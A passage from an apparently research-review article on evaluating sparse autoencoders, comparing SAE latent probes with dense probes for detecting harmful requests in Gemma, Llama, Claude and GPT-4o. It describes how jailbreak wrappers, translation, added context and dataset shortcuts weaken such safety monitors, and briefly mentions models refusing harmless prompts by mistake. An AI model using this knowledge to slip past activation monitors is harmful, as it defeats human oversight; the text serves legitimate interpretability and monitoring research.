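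He ran the same tests on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, which gives a small check on Gao and colleagues' result about width. The wider SAE has four times as many latents but did no better on sae-probes. Single-latent accuracy was 0.763 for both SAEs. With five latents, it was 0.806 for the narrower one and 0.800 for the wider one, a difference within the noise. This compares only two SAEs, which may differ in L0 as well as width. But sae-probes scores its probes on new examples, which limits how much a wider SAE gains from lucky matches.

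### Do the scores follow the truth when the truth is known?

Even if probe scores are consistent across repeated tests, they may not measure whether the latents are better. Chanin checked this on artificial activations, where the right answer is known. He used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates each activation from a few of 16,384 known directions. Unlike in the artificial data discussed earlier, many of these directions are arranged in families, in which a "child" direction can occur only when its "parent" does.

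He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five architectures and seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 latents. He assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent directions. For each SAE he computed two measures of true quality:

- **Direction match.** Pair each latent's decoder direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that fit best overall, and average the cosine similarities.
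- **Firing match.** Pair each latent with the true direction whose occurrences it follows most closely, and compute the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the direction is present, and $R$ is the share of the direction's occurrences on which the latent fires, then $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$.

The probes had to predict whether a given direction, or a combination of two or three, was present. Some of the directions were among the 4,096 that the SAEs had room to learn. The rest served as negative controls, because a good test shouldn't rank SAEs by how well they detect directions they don't track. The table gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and direction match across the 35 SAEs. It is +1 if the two measures rank the SAEs in the same order, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

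| What the probe had to predict | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learnable direction | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| A combination of learnable directions | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| A combination of learnable and other directions | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| One other direction (control) | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| A combination of other directions (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

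This is fairly good evidence for single-latent probing. Its scores follow true quality where they should (+0.70) and have almost no relation to it where they shouldn't (+0.01). It does worse on labels that combine directions, which are probably closer to real labels. Chanin's example is "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two directions, one for the capital and one for the small letter. One latent can capture only part of such a label. The 16-latent probe follows true quality much better for these labels.

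For single directions, however, the 16-latent probe does worse, probably because the task is too easy. The probe's accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, while the SAEs' direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore score almost perfectly on this test even when its directions are far from the true ones.

The scores correlate less well with firing match. For one learnable direction, the correlation is +0.31 with one latent and −0.22 with 16. Chanin attributes this to the probe setting its own threshold, which lets it ignore weak activations, so a latent that fires too often can still score well. This is a problem because concept alignment is about when a latent fires, which firing match reflects much more closely than direction match does.

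The negative control's result also depends on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the 16-latent test on three variants of the generator. When he made all directions occur 1.5 times as often, the correlation for directions the SAEs weren't tracking rose to +0.73, and when he made their strengths vary more, it rose to +0.67. He thinks directions that occur often enough become predictable from related latents. Each variant had only nine SAEs, including three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one, and a few extreme cases like these can produce a high correlation by themselves. Still, the control's near-zero correlation is not guaranteed on other data, and nobody knows which variant most resembles a real language model.

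### Can the scores separate similar SAEs?

Researchers often want to know whether a small change in training helped. Chanin tested this with Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activation from their first few latents alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full set. His four versions differed only in how many of these smaller groups each training step used, from one to four. He trained each version three times from different random starts.

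He then divided the variation in each score into parts due to the version, the random start and fluctuation between checkpoints of the same run. For single-latent accuracy on sae-probes, the version accounted for 27% of the variation. Its share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand simulations with pure noise, so the version did affect the score, but other factors accounted for most of the variation. On the older single-latent test, the version accounted for 5% and the random start for 71%. Each of the three random starts also gave a different winner on that test. This is weaker evidence against the test than it may seem, because three different winners would come up about 38% of the time by chance. Still, someone who had trained each version only once could not have known that the winner depended on the random start.

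Larger differences between SAEs are easier to detect. Chanin also trained four SAEs, using two quite different architectures at two sparsity levels, and saved 28 checkpoints of each. On sae-probes, the differences between the SAEs were five to seven times as large as the fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 14 times for reconstruction error. Accuracy on both probing tests also rose during training for all four SAEs, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues saw on GPT-4.

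### Random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* seems to contradict all this. Korznikov and colleagues report that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones on several standard tests, including single-latent probing. In two of their baselines, described earlier, the decoder directions stay at their random starting points (frozen decoder) or close to them (soft-frozen decoder). In their frozen-encoder baseline, the directions that read the latents from the activation stay random, and training changes only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

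They trained these alongside normal SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives their single-latent accuracies on SAEBench's older probing test, for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

| Model and layer | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
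| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.758 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.752 | 0.713 |

The headline comparison, 0.69 against 0.72, uses the best baseline in the first row. A gap that small is within the noise Chanin measured for this test, though on a different SAE. In the second row, the trained SAE leads the best baseline by nearly 0.05. Across both architectures, all three layers and two ways of choosing the random directions, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons. Each comparison used three runs, too few for the other nine to show that the SAEs were equally good. The probing results therefore don't support saying that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs.

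There is also a reason to discount two of the three baselines here. A probe uses only the encoder's output, and the encoders in the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs were free to learn, so they aren't random. Only the frozen-encoder SAE has random encoder directions, and it has the lowest score on the first two rows.

Chanin ran a harsher version of the same check. He gave a Gemma Scope SAE random weights throughout and set one threshold for all its latents so that L0 stayed about the same. On a reduced version of the older test with five latents, accuracy fell by 0.114, from 0.858 to 0.744. The drop was almost the same, 0.118, for Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder on layer 12, which got 0.731 with five latents against 0.849 for the trained SAE. On sae-probes, Chanin's random SAE got 0.745 against 0.881 for the trained one.

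The measurements therefore don't conflict, but the two works differ in how much importance they give the gap. Chanin counts the test as passed because the random SAE scores far below the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues ask whether a good score is enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful latents, and they are right that it isn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so the random SAE gets nearly two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on sae-probes. Chanin warns that the random SAE could be mistaken for a weak but meaningful one.

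Overfitting can't explain why random directions do so well, since these accuracies were measured on new examples. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the number of latents, as some of the 73,728 are bound to correlate with a concept. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the best of $M$ random directions has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$ with any given direction, which is only about 0.1 for $M = 73{,}728$ and $n = 2{,}304$. But texts about different topics, or in different languages, differ along many directions at once, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random latent can therefore pick up much information without pointing at the concept. It is sensible to report the score of a random SAE of the same width and L0 next to the real one.

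### Better reconstruction without better probing

Researchers usually introduce a new SAE architecture by showing that it reconstructs activations better at the same L0. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that the architectures with better reconstruction were not better for probing.

In a more extreme case, Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that explained 85% of the variance and had a single-latent accuracy of 0.704. A version with a frozen random decoder explained only 46% but had almost the same accuracy, 0.702. With five latents, the trained SAE reached 0.843 and the random-decoder version 0.771, which suggests that the single-latent test missed a real difference between them.

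Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs provide a milder example. From all three random starts, the version with one smaller group per training step had the lowest reconstruction error, but the version with two groups had the highest five-latent accuracy on sae-probes.

This isn't very surprising, because a concept affects reconstruction error only as much as it contributes to the variance in the activations. Suppose the direction for some concept accounts for 0.1% of that variance. A perfect latent for the concept could raise the explained variance by at most 0.1 percentage points. An SAE could improve from 79% to 85% by reconstructing everything else more accurately and still have no latent for the concept. Reconstruction and probe scores do improve together during training, as an initially untrained SAE learns to represent the activations. That gives little reason to expect that when two finished SAEs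 differ slightly in reconstruction error, the one with the lower error will also have the better probe score.

### Does the model use what the probe can read?

Even a reliable probe score well above a random SAE's does not show that the model uses the latent. For example, a probe might infer a dish's country from the ingredients in a recipe even if the model never uses the country.

Chanin's audit shows that an SAE can keep its probe score even when its latents no longer work for editing the model. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's decoder directions, so that every latent fired just as before but wrote some other latent's direction back into the model. Accuracy on sae-probes was 0.881 both before and after the shuffle. He also ran RAVEL, a test that edits facts inside the model. RAVEL might take latent values from the word "Tokyo", put them in place of those for "Paris", and check whether the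 model now puts Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, no better than the random SAE's.

One check on a probe score is a random-label control, in which researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of latent. Any drop in loss below that of guessing is then due to chance. This control is useful when researchers score a probe on the same examples they used to fit it. On new examples, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should do about as well as guessing, so a harder test is whether the trained SAE beats a random SAE on the real labels. Neither control tests whether the model uses the latent.

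Ablation does. The researcher sets a latent to zero, decodes, and lets the rest of the model run on the result. If the output doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on that latent for that input (or another latent made up for the loss). Gao and colleagues ablated latents one at a time in GPT-2 small and recorded the changes $d_1,\dots,d_N$ in the model's scores for every possible token at 16 positions. They then computed what fraction of the scores the latent effectively changed:

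$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |d_i|\right)^2}{N\sum_i d_i^2}$$

This fraction is 1 if all the scores change equally, and $1/N$ if only one changes. It was 10–14% for latents and about 60% for single entries of the residual stream, so latents have much more specific effects. But doubling every $d_i$ leaves the fraction the same, so a latent with a tiny effect can score as well as one with a large effect. The measure also uses no labels. Connecting it to a probe result would require ablating the latent that the probe selected and checking the behaviour that the concept is supposed to influence.

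SAEBench has two tests that combine ablation with labels. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several professions, ablates the latents that matter most to one of them, and checks that the other probes stay accurate. Both tests measure probe accuracy, so they show whether the SAE isolates a concept, but not whether the language model uses it.

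Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. On the artificial data, a perfect SAE got a worse SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with direction match was +0.65 with 10 latents ablated but −0.64 with 500, so with 500 the better SAEs mostly got worse scores. At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with direction match (−0.03) and a higher one for directions the SAEs weren't tracking (+0.42). With 50 or more latents ablated, TPP scores got worse as training went on. These failures are specific to the two tests and aren't evidence against ablation in general.

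RAVEL is much less noisy, and it does measure the model's own output. Yet on Korznikov and colleagues' layer 12 SAEs, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.728 and the fully trained one 0.720. One reason may be that RAVEL learns which latents to swap, and may swap many of them. If a large enough group of latents can produce the edit together, a high score is weak evidence about any single latent.

### Editing the input

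Another check is to change the concept in the input and see whether the latent responds. This tests the step from concept to latent, whereas ablation tests the step from latent to output. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes such as "spotted breast", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them.

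They first matched latents to labels, allowing up to three latents per label. The procedure treats each latent as on or off and works as follows:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the label.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which it fires, and pick the latent that best matches those that remain.
3. Count the group as active whenever any of its latents is, and stop once another latent no longer raises the group's F1 score.

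Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. One latent fires on 50 of them and on nothing else, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. A second fires on 40 of the other 50 and on 10 images without stripes. Together they fire on 90 of the striped images and 10 without stripes, for an F1 score of 0.90. A single-latent test would give this SAE a lower score because the concept is spread over two latents.

Wider SAEs had better matching scores even when untrained, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same width. Gao and colleagues did not make this correction when they compared widths.

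In the second stage, they used an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. Their edit score adds how often the "spotted" group switches on to how often the "plain" group switches off, then subtracts how often either does the reverse. In the everyday scenes they only removed objects, so only switching off counts. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both kinds of pictures.

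Klotz and colleagues tried widths from 128 to 4,096. These are the results on CLIP for groups of latents:

| SAE type | Birds: matching score | Birds: edit score | Everyday scenes: edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond 512–1,024 |
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score | Falls beyond 512–1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Highest at 4,096 | Roughly steady | Falls only at 4,096 |
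| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off |

The TopK result on birds is the main reason to be wary of relying on probe scores. As the SAE got wider, its latents matched the labels better but responded less when the attribute itself changed. Presumably more of the matches depended on things that tend to accompany the attribute, such as the species of bird or the background. On the everyday scenes, matching scores rose with width for every type of SAE, and most edit scores eventually fell. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on birds, however, the two scores rose and fell together, so the matching score alone would have been enough to choose a good width.

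It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The widest SAE here has 4,096 latents, while Gao and colleagues' largest has 16 million. In wider SAEs, a concept may split among more than three latents, which would make the cap on group size a problem. The edit score also treats latents as on or off, so a latent that drops from a very strong activation to a very weak one counts as not having responded. The method itself should transfer easily, though, because writing two requests that differ in a single respect, such as how to poison a dog and how to treat a poisoned one, is probably easier than changing one feature of a bird in a photograph without altering anything else.

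## How well do latents separate safe requests from unsafe ones?

Two requests can share nearly all their words even though only one is harmful, so a latent that responds to alarming vocabulary is a poor detector of unsafe requests. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared single SAE latents and small groups of latents with a dense probe on the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. The test included many requests of this kind.

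They had expected the SAE to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. A dense probe has thousands of weights and can use any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. A probe on a few meaningful latents can use fewer such patterns, so it might have to rely on the concept itself.

### Disguised requests and harmless look-alikes

The label was harmful intent, meaning the user asks for something harmful or for help in causing harm. A request kept the label even if the model complied with it, so the probes had to detect a property of the request rather than a refusal.

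The training set contained harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The OOD set combined AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, with in-house chat data and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

They then made both classes harder to classify. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply, such as asking it to play a character. They made other harmful requests harmless by keeping the text but changing the task, for example to counting the words in the request, which the model can do without carrying it out. They used four jailbreaks and two harmless tasks in the training data, and two other jailbreaks and two other harmless tasks in the OOD set. Where they had jailbreaks of different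 strengths, they trained on the weaker ones. This gave 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples.

The disguises in the DeepMind experiment all left the original request in the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) calls such attacks wrappers and distinguishes them from attacks that paraphrase or rewrite the request. Wrappers are easier to detect because the harmful sentence is still in the prompt, so the experiment is weak evidence about detecting rewritten requests.

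### One latent, twenty latents and the whole activation

The dense probe on layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set, which the researchers had used to choose them. Overfitting and unfamiliar jailbreaks therefore can't fully explain the poor results. On the OOD set, the best latent came close to the dense probe in some cases, but only after the researchers had trained the SAE further on chat data.

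They also tried k-sparse probes with $k$ from 2 to 50. With 5 or more latents, the probes came close to the dense probe, although a small gap generally remained. Fitting the training set took about 20 latents. These larger probes did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but their performance dropped more than the dense probe's on the OOD set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

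The rule for choosing the latents probably didn't cause the poor separation. Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they used the difference between class means, which favours latents with large values, or an L1-penalised regression.

One limitation of the test is that the dense probe left almost no room for improvement. An SAE probe could tie with it or lose to it, but could hardly beat it. Still, small differences near the top of the AUROC scale can matter a great deal in practice. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests and misses a share $u$ of the harmful ones. Every harmful request it misses scores below all the harmless requests that set off false alarms. At least $0.01u$ of all pairs are therefore in the wrong order, which gives

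$$u \le \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{0.01}$$

At an AUROC of 0.999, the monitor misses at most 10% of harmful requests. At 0.99 or below, the formula sets no limit on the share it could miss. For example, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only about 30% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

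### Better latents and lost information

The DeepMind researchers suspected that their test had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. Their existing SAEs for the chat model came from Gemma Scope and had been trained on the model's activations on ordinary web-style text, formatted as if a user had typed it, rather than on activations from the model's own conversations. The researchers trained some SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others on it. The two methods worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

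Nothing else the researchers tried made a clear difference. They restarted some latents from random values before fine-tuning, in case all the existing ones already represented something else, and they added the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data. They acknowledge that their set-up may have been too noisy to detect a modest improvement.

They also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If $v$ holds the probe's weights, $c$ is its constant and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, then

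$$v\cdot\hat{x}+c=\sum_{i=1}^{M}(v\cdot d_i)\,z_i+\text{constant}$$

Such a probe uses every active latent, so no loss can come from limiting it to a few. But it is less flexible than an ordinary probe on all the latents, because each latent's weight must equal $v\cdot d_i$. The table shows how much AUROC the probe lost compared with the dense probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training set | Test set | OOD set |
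|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The OOD loss of 0.048 lowers the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe therefore ranks about 49 of every 1,000 pairs of a harmful and a harmless request in the wrong order, up from about 1. Fine-tuning reduced this loss by a fifth, but it closed half the gap for probes on the latents. That would make sense if fine-tuning mainly gathered the concept into fewer latents and did less to preserve information that the SAE had been losing.

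Smith and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. The drop could also occur because the probe found a direction that works on requests like those in the training set but transfers badly to the OOD requests, even though another direction in the reconstruction would have worked on both. The loss is tiny on requests like those in the training set, so the reconstruction keeps nearly everything the probe needs for them. Fitting a probe to reconstructions of the OOD requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

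Preliminary work that Anthropic published in 2024, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, gives more direct evidence of information outside the latents. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding a signal from the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild closed the gap. A classifier on this leftover part alone did about as well as one on the latents. The team suggests that their L1 penalty had shrunk the latents, which left a little of each latent's direction in the leftover part. Shrinkage can't explain the DeepMind result if the SAE there uses JumpReLU, as those in Gemma Scope do, because JumpReLU doesn't shrink active latents.

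### Studies in which latents did better

In their main comparison, Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers trained on latents were competitive with classifiers trained on raw activations. They trained both kinds on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which their SAE had a million latents. The latent classifiers could use all the latents, with an L1 penalty on the weights. When they used each latent's maximum value over the prompt, they matched or slightly outperformed the raw-activation classifiers on the synthetic prompts. On the human-written prompts, the raw-activation classifiers did slightly better for Sonnet. The researchers considered raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when only accuracy matters.

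OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for several kinds of restricted content, and focused on harassment and violence. Their SAE had about half a million latents and an L0 of 64. They pooled the latents in the same way, kept the 1,000 with the largest difference between class means, and fitted a logistic regression to them. With enough training examples, the regression beat a dense probe on the last token.

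The test sets in the OpenAI study were fairly small. The harassment set had 149 positive and 373 negative passages, which gives an AUROC of 0.9 a standard error of about 0.018. Two probes tested on the same passages share much of this error, so a difference between them smaller than 0.018 can still be real.

| Study | Kind of harm | Latents available to the probe | Against a dense probe, similar data | Against a dense probe, new kind of data |
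|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Any harmful intent | 1 to 50 | One latent much worse, several almost equal | Worse |
| Bricken and colleagues | Biological weapons | All | Equal or slightly better | Better on translated and encoded prompts, slightly worse on human-written ones |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment and violence | 1,000 | Better | Worse in two of four comparisons |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A low probe loss would require one latent to be enough, and neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI researchers claimed that it was. Tillman and Mossing also tried fewer latents and found that, with the most training data, 10 were competitive with 1,000 for harassment. The DeepMind researchers needed a similar number, 5 to 20, for harmful intent.

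### One token or the whole text

Pooling made a large difference in two of the studies. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes did much worse on the last token alone than with pooling. It didn't matter whether they applied the SAE's threshold before taking the maximum. Pooling made the probe worse for raw activations. A single entry of the activation vector has no consistent meaning, so its largest value over hundreds of tokens is probably not very informative.

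Smith and colleagues found that pooling helped only slightly. Reading the marker that closes the user's turn worked nearly as well, and they suspect that the model gathers information about harmful intent there. Text length may also matter, because a violent sentence early in a long conversation may have little effect on the activations at the end. Smith and colleagues avoided jailbreaks that would have made their prompts very long, whereas the OpenAI passages often ran to hundreds of tokens and some were whole conversations.

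Another experiment by Tillman and Mossing supports this explanation. After each passage, they added a question asking whether it contained harassment or violence, then fitted a dense probe to the last token. This probe did about as well as the SAE probe when there was plenty of training data, and better when there was little. Combining the question with the SAE added almost nothing. They suggest that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at the end, while pooling collects it from wherever it appears. If so, the SAE probe's advantage came largely from reading every token. They didn't compare the SAE probe with a dense probe that learns which tokens to read. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, such a probe removed most of the pooled latents' advantage.

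Pooling can also make classification worse. When Tillman and Mossing classified film reviews as positive or negative, pooled latents did worse than the last token when there were few training examples. They think the last token already contained most of the signal and the other tokens added noise. Bricken and colleagues also got better results from the last token than from pooling on their human-written prompts. Pooling gave their classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, which may have made overfitting to the synthetic training data easier.

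### What the SAE learned from

The SAEs' training data also differed between the studies. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat, none of it chosen for the classification tasks. Bricken and colleagues used much more biology data than usual, up to 90% of the total in one case. This improved the classifiers on every test set except the human-written one. They also found that if a model had been trained on conversations with markers for who is speaking, the data for the SAE and the classifier needed those markers too.

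Adding the probe's prompts to the SAE's training data didn't help in the DeepMind experiment. The amount of data may explain the difference, since a few thousand prompts, even repeated many times, are far less varied than a training set that is mostly biology.

Chat data may matter because training a model for chat can move the direction that the SAE needs to find. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that in Gemma 3, the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned by 73 degrees between the base model and the chat model. Using the base model's direction on the chat model lowered the AUROC by 0.057 and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 0.751 to 0.175. Each model's own direction still had an AUROC above 0.969. An SAE trained only on the base model could therefore lack a latent for the new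 direction. However, Gemma 3 was the exception among four model families, and the DeepMind experiment used Gemma 2, so this may not have happened there.

### Broad and narrow kinds of harm

Prompts about biological weapons cover a narrower range of subjects than harmful prompts in general, which include fraud, poisoning and threats. Bricken and colleagues could illustrate their classifier with a simple decision tree that used three latents. One fired on dangerous pathogens and the other two on particular steps in making a weapon from them. Their more accurate trees were deeper, and even those did worse than a logistic regression. But the three-latent tree shows how a harmful request can combine narrower concepts that an SAE has latents for.

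An SAE might therefore have many useful safety latents and no good latent for "unsafe". In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for these narrower latents in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model. Explaining every latent in every SAE would have been too expensive, so they designed a quick way to choose which SAE to explain.

They took 10,000 queries about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. For each query, they had a language model write a second version that left out the sensitive concept and changed as little else as possible. If $C_{ik}$ is 1 when latent $k$ fires on the original of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $D_{ik}$ is the same for the edited version, the latent's score over $n$ pairs is

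$$f_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_{ik}\,(1-D_{ik})$$

For each latent, $f_k$ is the share of pairs in which the latent fires on the original but does not fire once the concept is removed. An SAE's score is the number of latents with $f_k$ above 0.25. A second version averages $f_k$ over all latents.

They then compared this score with the number of safety-related latents they found by filtering and explaining the latents in full. The table gives the results for SAEs with 20,480 latents on the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks.

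| L0 | Reconstruction error | Latents with $f_k$ above 0.25 | Safety-related latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The SAE with by far the lowest reconstruction error had no safety-related latents. It was hardly sparse, with 2,000 of its 20,480 latents active on each token, and could rebuild activations without dedicating latents to rare subjects. The quick score ranked these five SAEs in the same order as the full count. It was less accurate on a sixth SAE, trained on the residual stream with an L0 of 200. That SAE scored 120, slightly below the first SAE in the table, but had 505 safety-related latents.

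This agreement comes partly from how the latents were selected. To count as safety-related, a latent had to fire on more than 20% of the queries about some concept, and at least three-quarters of its firings had to be on those queries. The filter and the quick score both favour latents that fire on the original queries more than on the edited ones. A more independent check would test whether people find the latents useful, or whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. Weng and colleagues changed a few latents and saw the expected effects on the model's output, but they don't treat this as a systematic test.

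They also measured the loss of the best single latent, as Gao and colleagues had done, and found it unstable. It varied with the kind of harm and depended heavily on the data. They concluded that this measure needs many categories to be informative. The accuracy of $k$-sparse probes depended largely on $k$.

The disagreement arises partly because a latent can pass the filter and still have a high probe loss. For example, a latent that fires on 201 of 1,000 queries with a concept and 66 of 1,000 without it barely passes, but it lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673 nats. Even if it never fired on queries without the concept, the loss would be 0.618. An SAE could have a thousand such latents and a poor probe loss for every broad category. Probe loss is more relevant for a single alarm that covers all unsafe requests, while the number of narrow latents is more useful for finding out what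 kind of unsafe content a request contains.

### What changes between training and testing

Latents can do better or worse than raw activations when the test prompts are in a new language. Bricken and colleagues translated one of their synthetic test sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some of it in formats such as base64. Their classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96 on these prompts, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on passages in other languages, and their SAE probes generalised poorly compared with the dense probe. When they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, the methods performed more similarly.

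The two studies used different kinds of test data and compared probes differently. The Anthropic set kept the same prompts and changed only their form, while OpenAI's non-English passages were new text that could also differ in subject and style. Tillman and Mossing compared out-of-distribution (OOD) scores between probes that did equally well on familiar data. A probe can do badly in that comparison and still have a higher OOD score than another probe if it scored higher on familiar data.

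In one case, Weng and colleagues gave their model a request involving human trafficking in English and in Hindi. It refused in English but gave a harmful answer in Hindi. One latent for exploitation and trafficking fell from 0.62 in English to 0 in Hindi, and two related latents fell by smaller amounts. Judged by the labels, the latent failed to detect a harmful request. But the model seems to have missed the harm too, so the latent may have accurately reflected what the model recognised.

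Adding text around a request also changes which latents are active. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this for 27 SAEs on eight language models. In every SAE, irrelevant context or a new format around a prompt caused larger consistent changes in the latents than small edits to its wording or punctuation did.

Mei and Ma then fitted safety probes to SAE latents in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. For each prompt, they selected up to 20 latents that changed strongly and in the same direction across several altered versions. On further altered versions, these latents accounted for 43% of the summed absolute effects of all latents on the probe's score in Gemma and 56% in Llama. The alterations preserved the request's meaning and were much milder than jailbreaks. Because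 so few latents can account for so much of the change, a probe that depends on only a few could be vulnerable if one of them responds to such alterations. Mei and Ma didn't test whether dense probes are more robust.

The hardest test so far of how probes perform on new data leaves out whole datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 sources. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads while working. After merging two sources that were nearly the same, he trained probes on all the sources but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each source.

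On Llama 3.1 8B, the dense probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same sources and 0.912 when they came from different ones. A probe on an SAE with about 131,000 latents scored 0.838 on the left-out sources, misordering nearly twice as many safe-unsafe pairs as the dense probe. The dense probe read layer 31 and the SAE probe read layer 27, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because a dense probe on layer 27 was slightly more accurate than one on layer 31. Both probes read only the last token of the user's message, so the comparison doesn't test whether pooling across tokens would help the SAE probe.

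The dense probe's near-perfect OOD score in the DeepMind experiment therefore doesn't carry over to every new source of prompts. Fomin's dense probe classified only 43% of HarmBench prompts correctly when HarmBench was left out of the training data. Accuracy rose to 65% when the probe instead read the last token before the model's reply. The probes did poorly partly because they had learned to recognise the datasets themselves. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential latents were predictive only because of which datasets were in the training mix.

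## What do the labels mark, and how should they be chosen?

Many of Fomin's datasets contained only malicious prompts or only benign ones, so his probes could learn to predict a prompt's label by recognising which dataset it came from. Of the 17 datasets he used for testing, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Every probe score depends on decisions about what to label and where to find examples. Gao and colleagues acknowledged assuming that the labelled concepts are natural ones for a model to have. That assumption is fairly safe for "written in German" but much riskier for "unsafe", because the word has several meanings and people often disagree about what it applies to.

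### What "unsafe" can mean

An "unsafe" label could mark a harmful topic, an intention to cause harm, a breach of the chatbot operator's rules, or simply a request that the model refuses. Most plainly awful requests get the same label under all four definitions. These made-up requests don't:

| Request | Harmful topic | Harmful intent | Breaks the operator's rules | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
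| How many words are in "Tell me how to poison a dog"? | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| How to poison a dog, inside a jailbreak that works | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do I kill a Python process? | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| What is a safe dose of ibuprofen? (to a bank's chatbot that may discuss only banking) | No | No | Yes | Probably |

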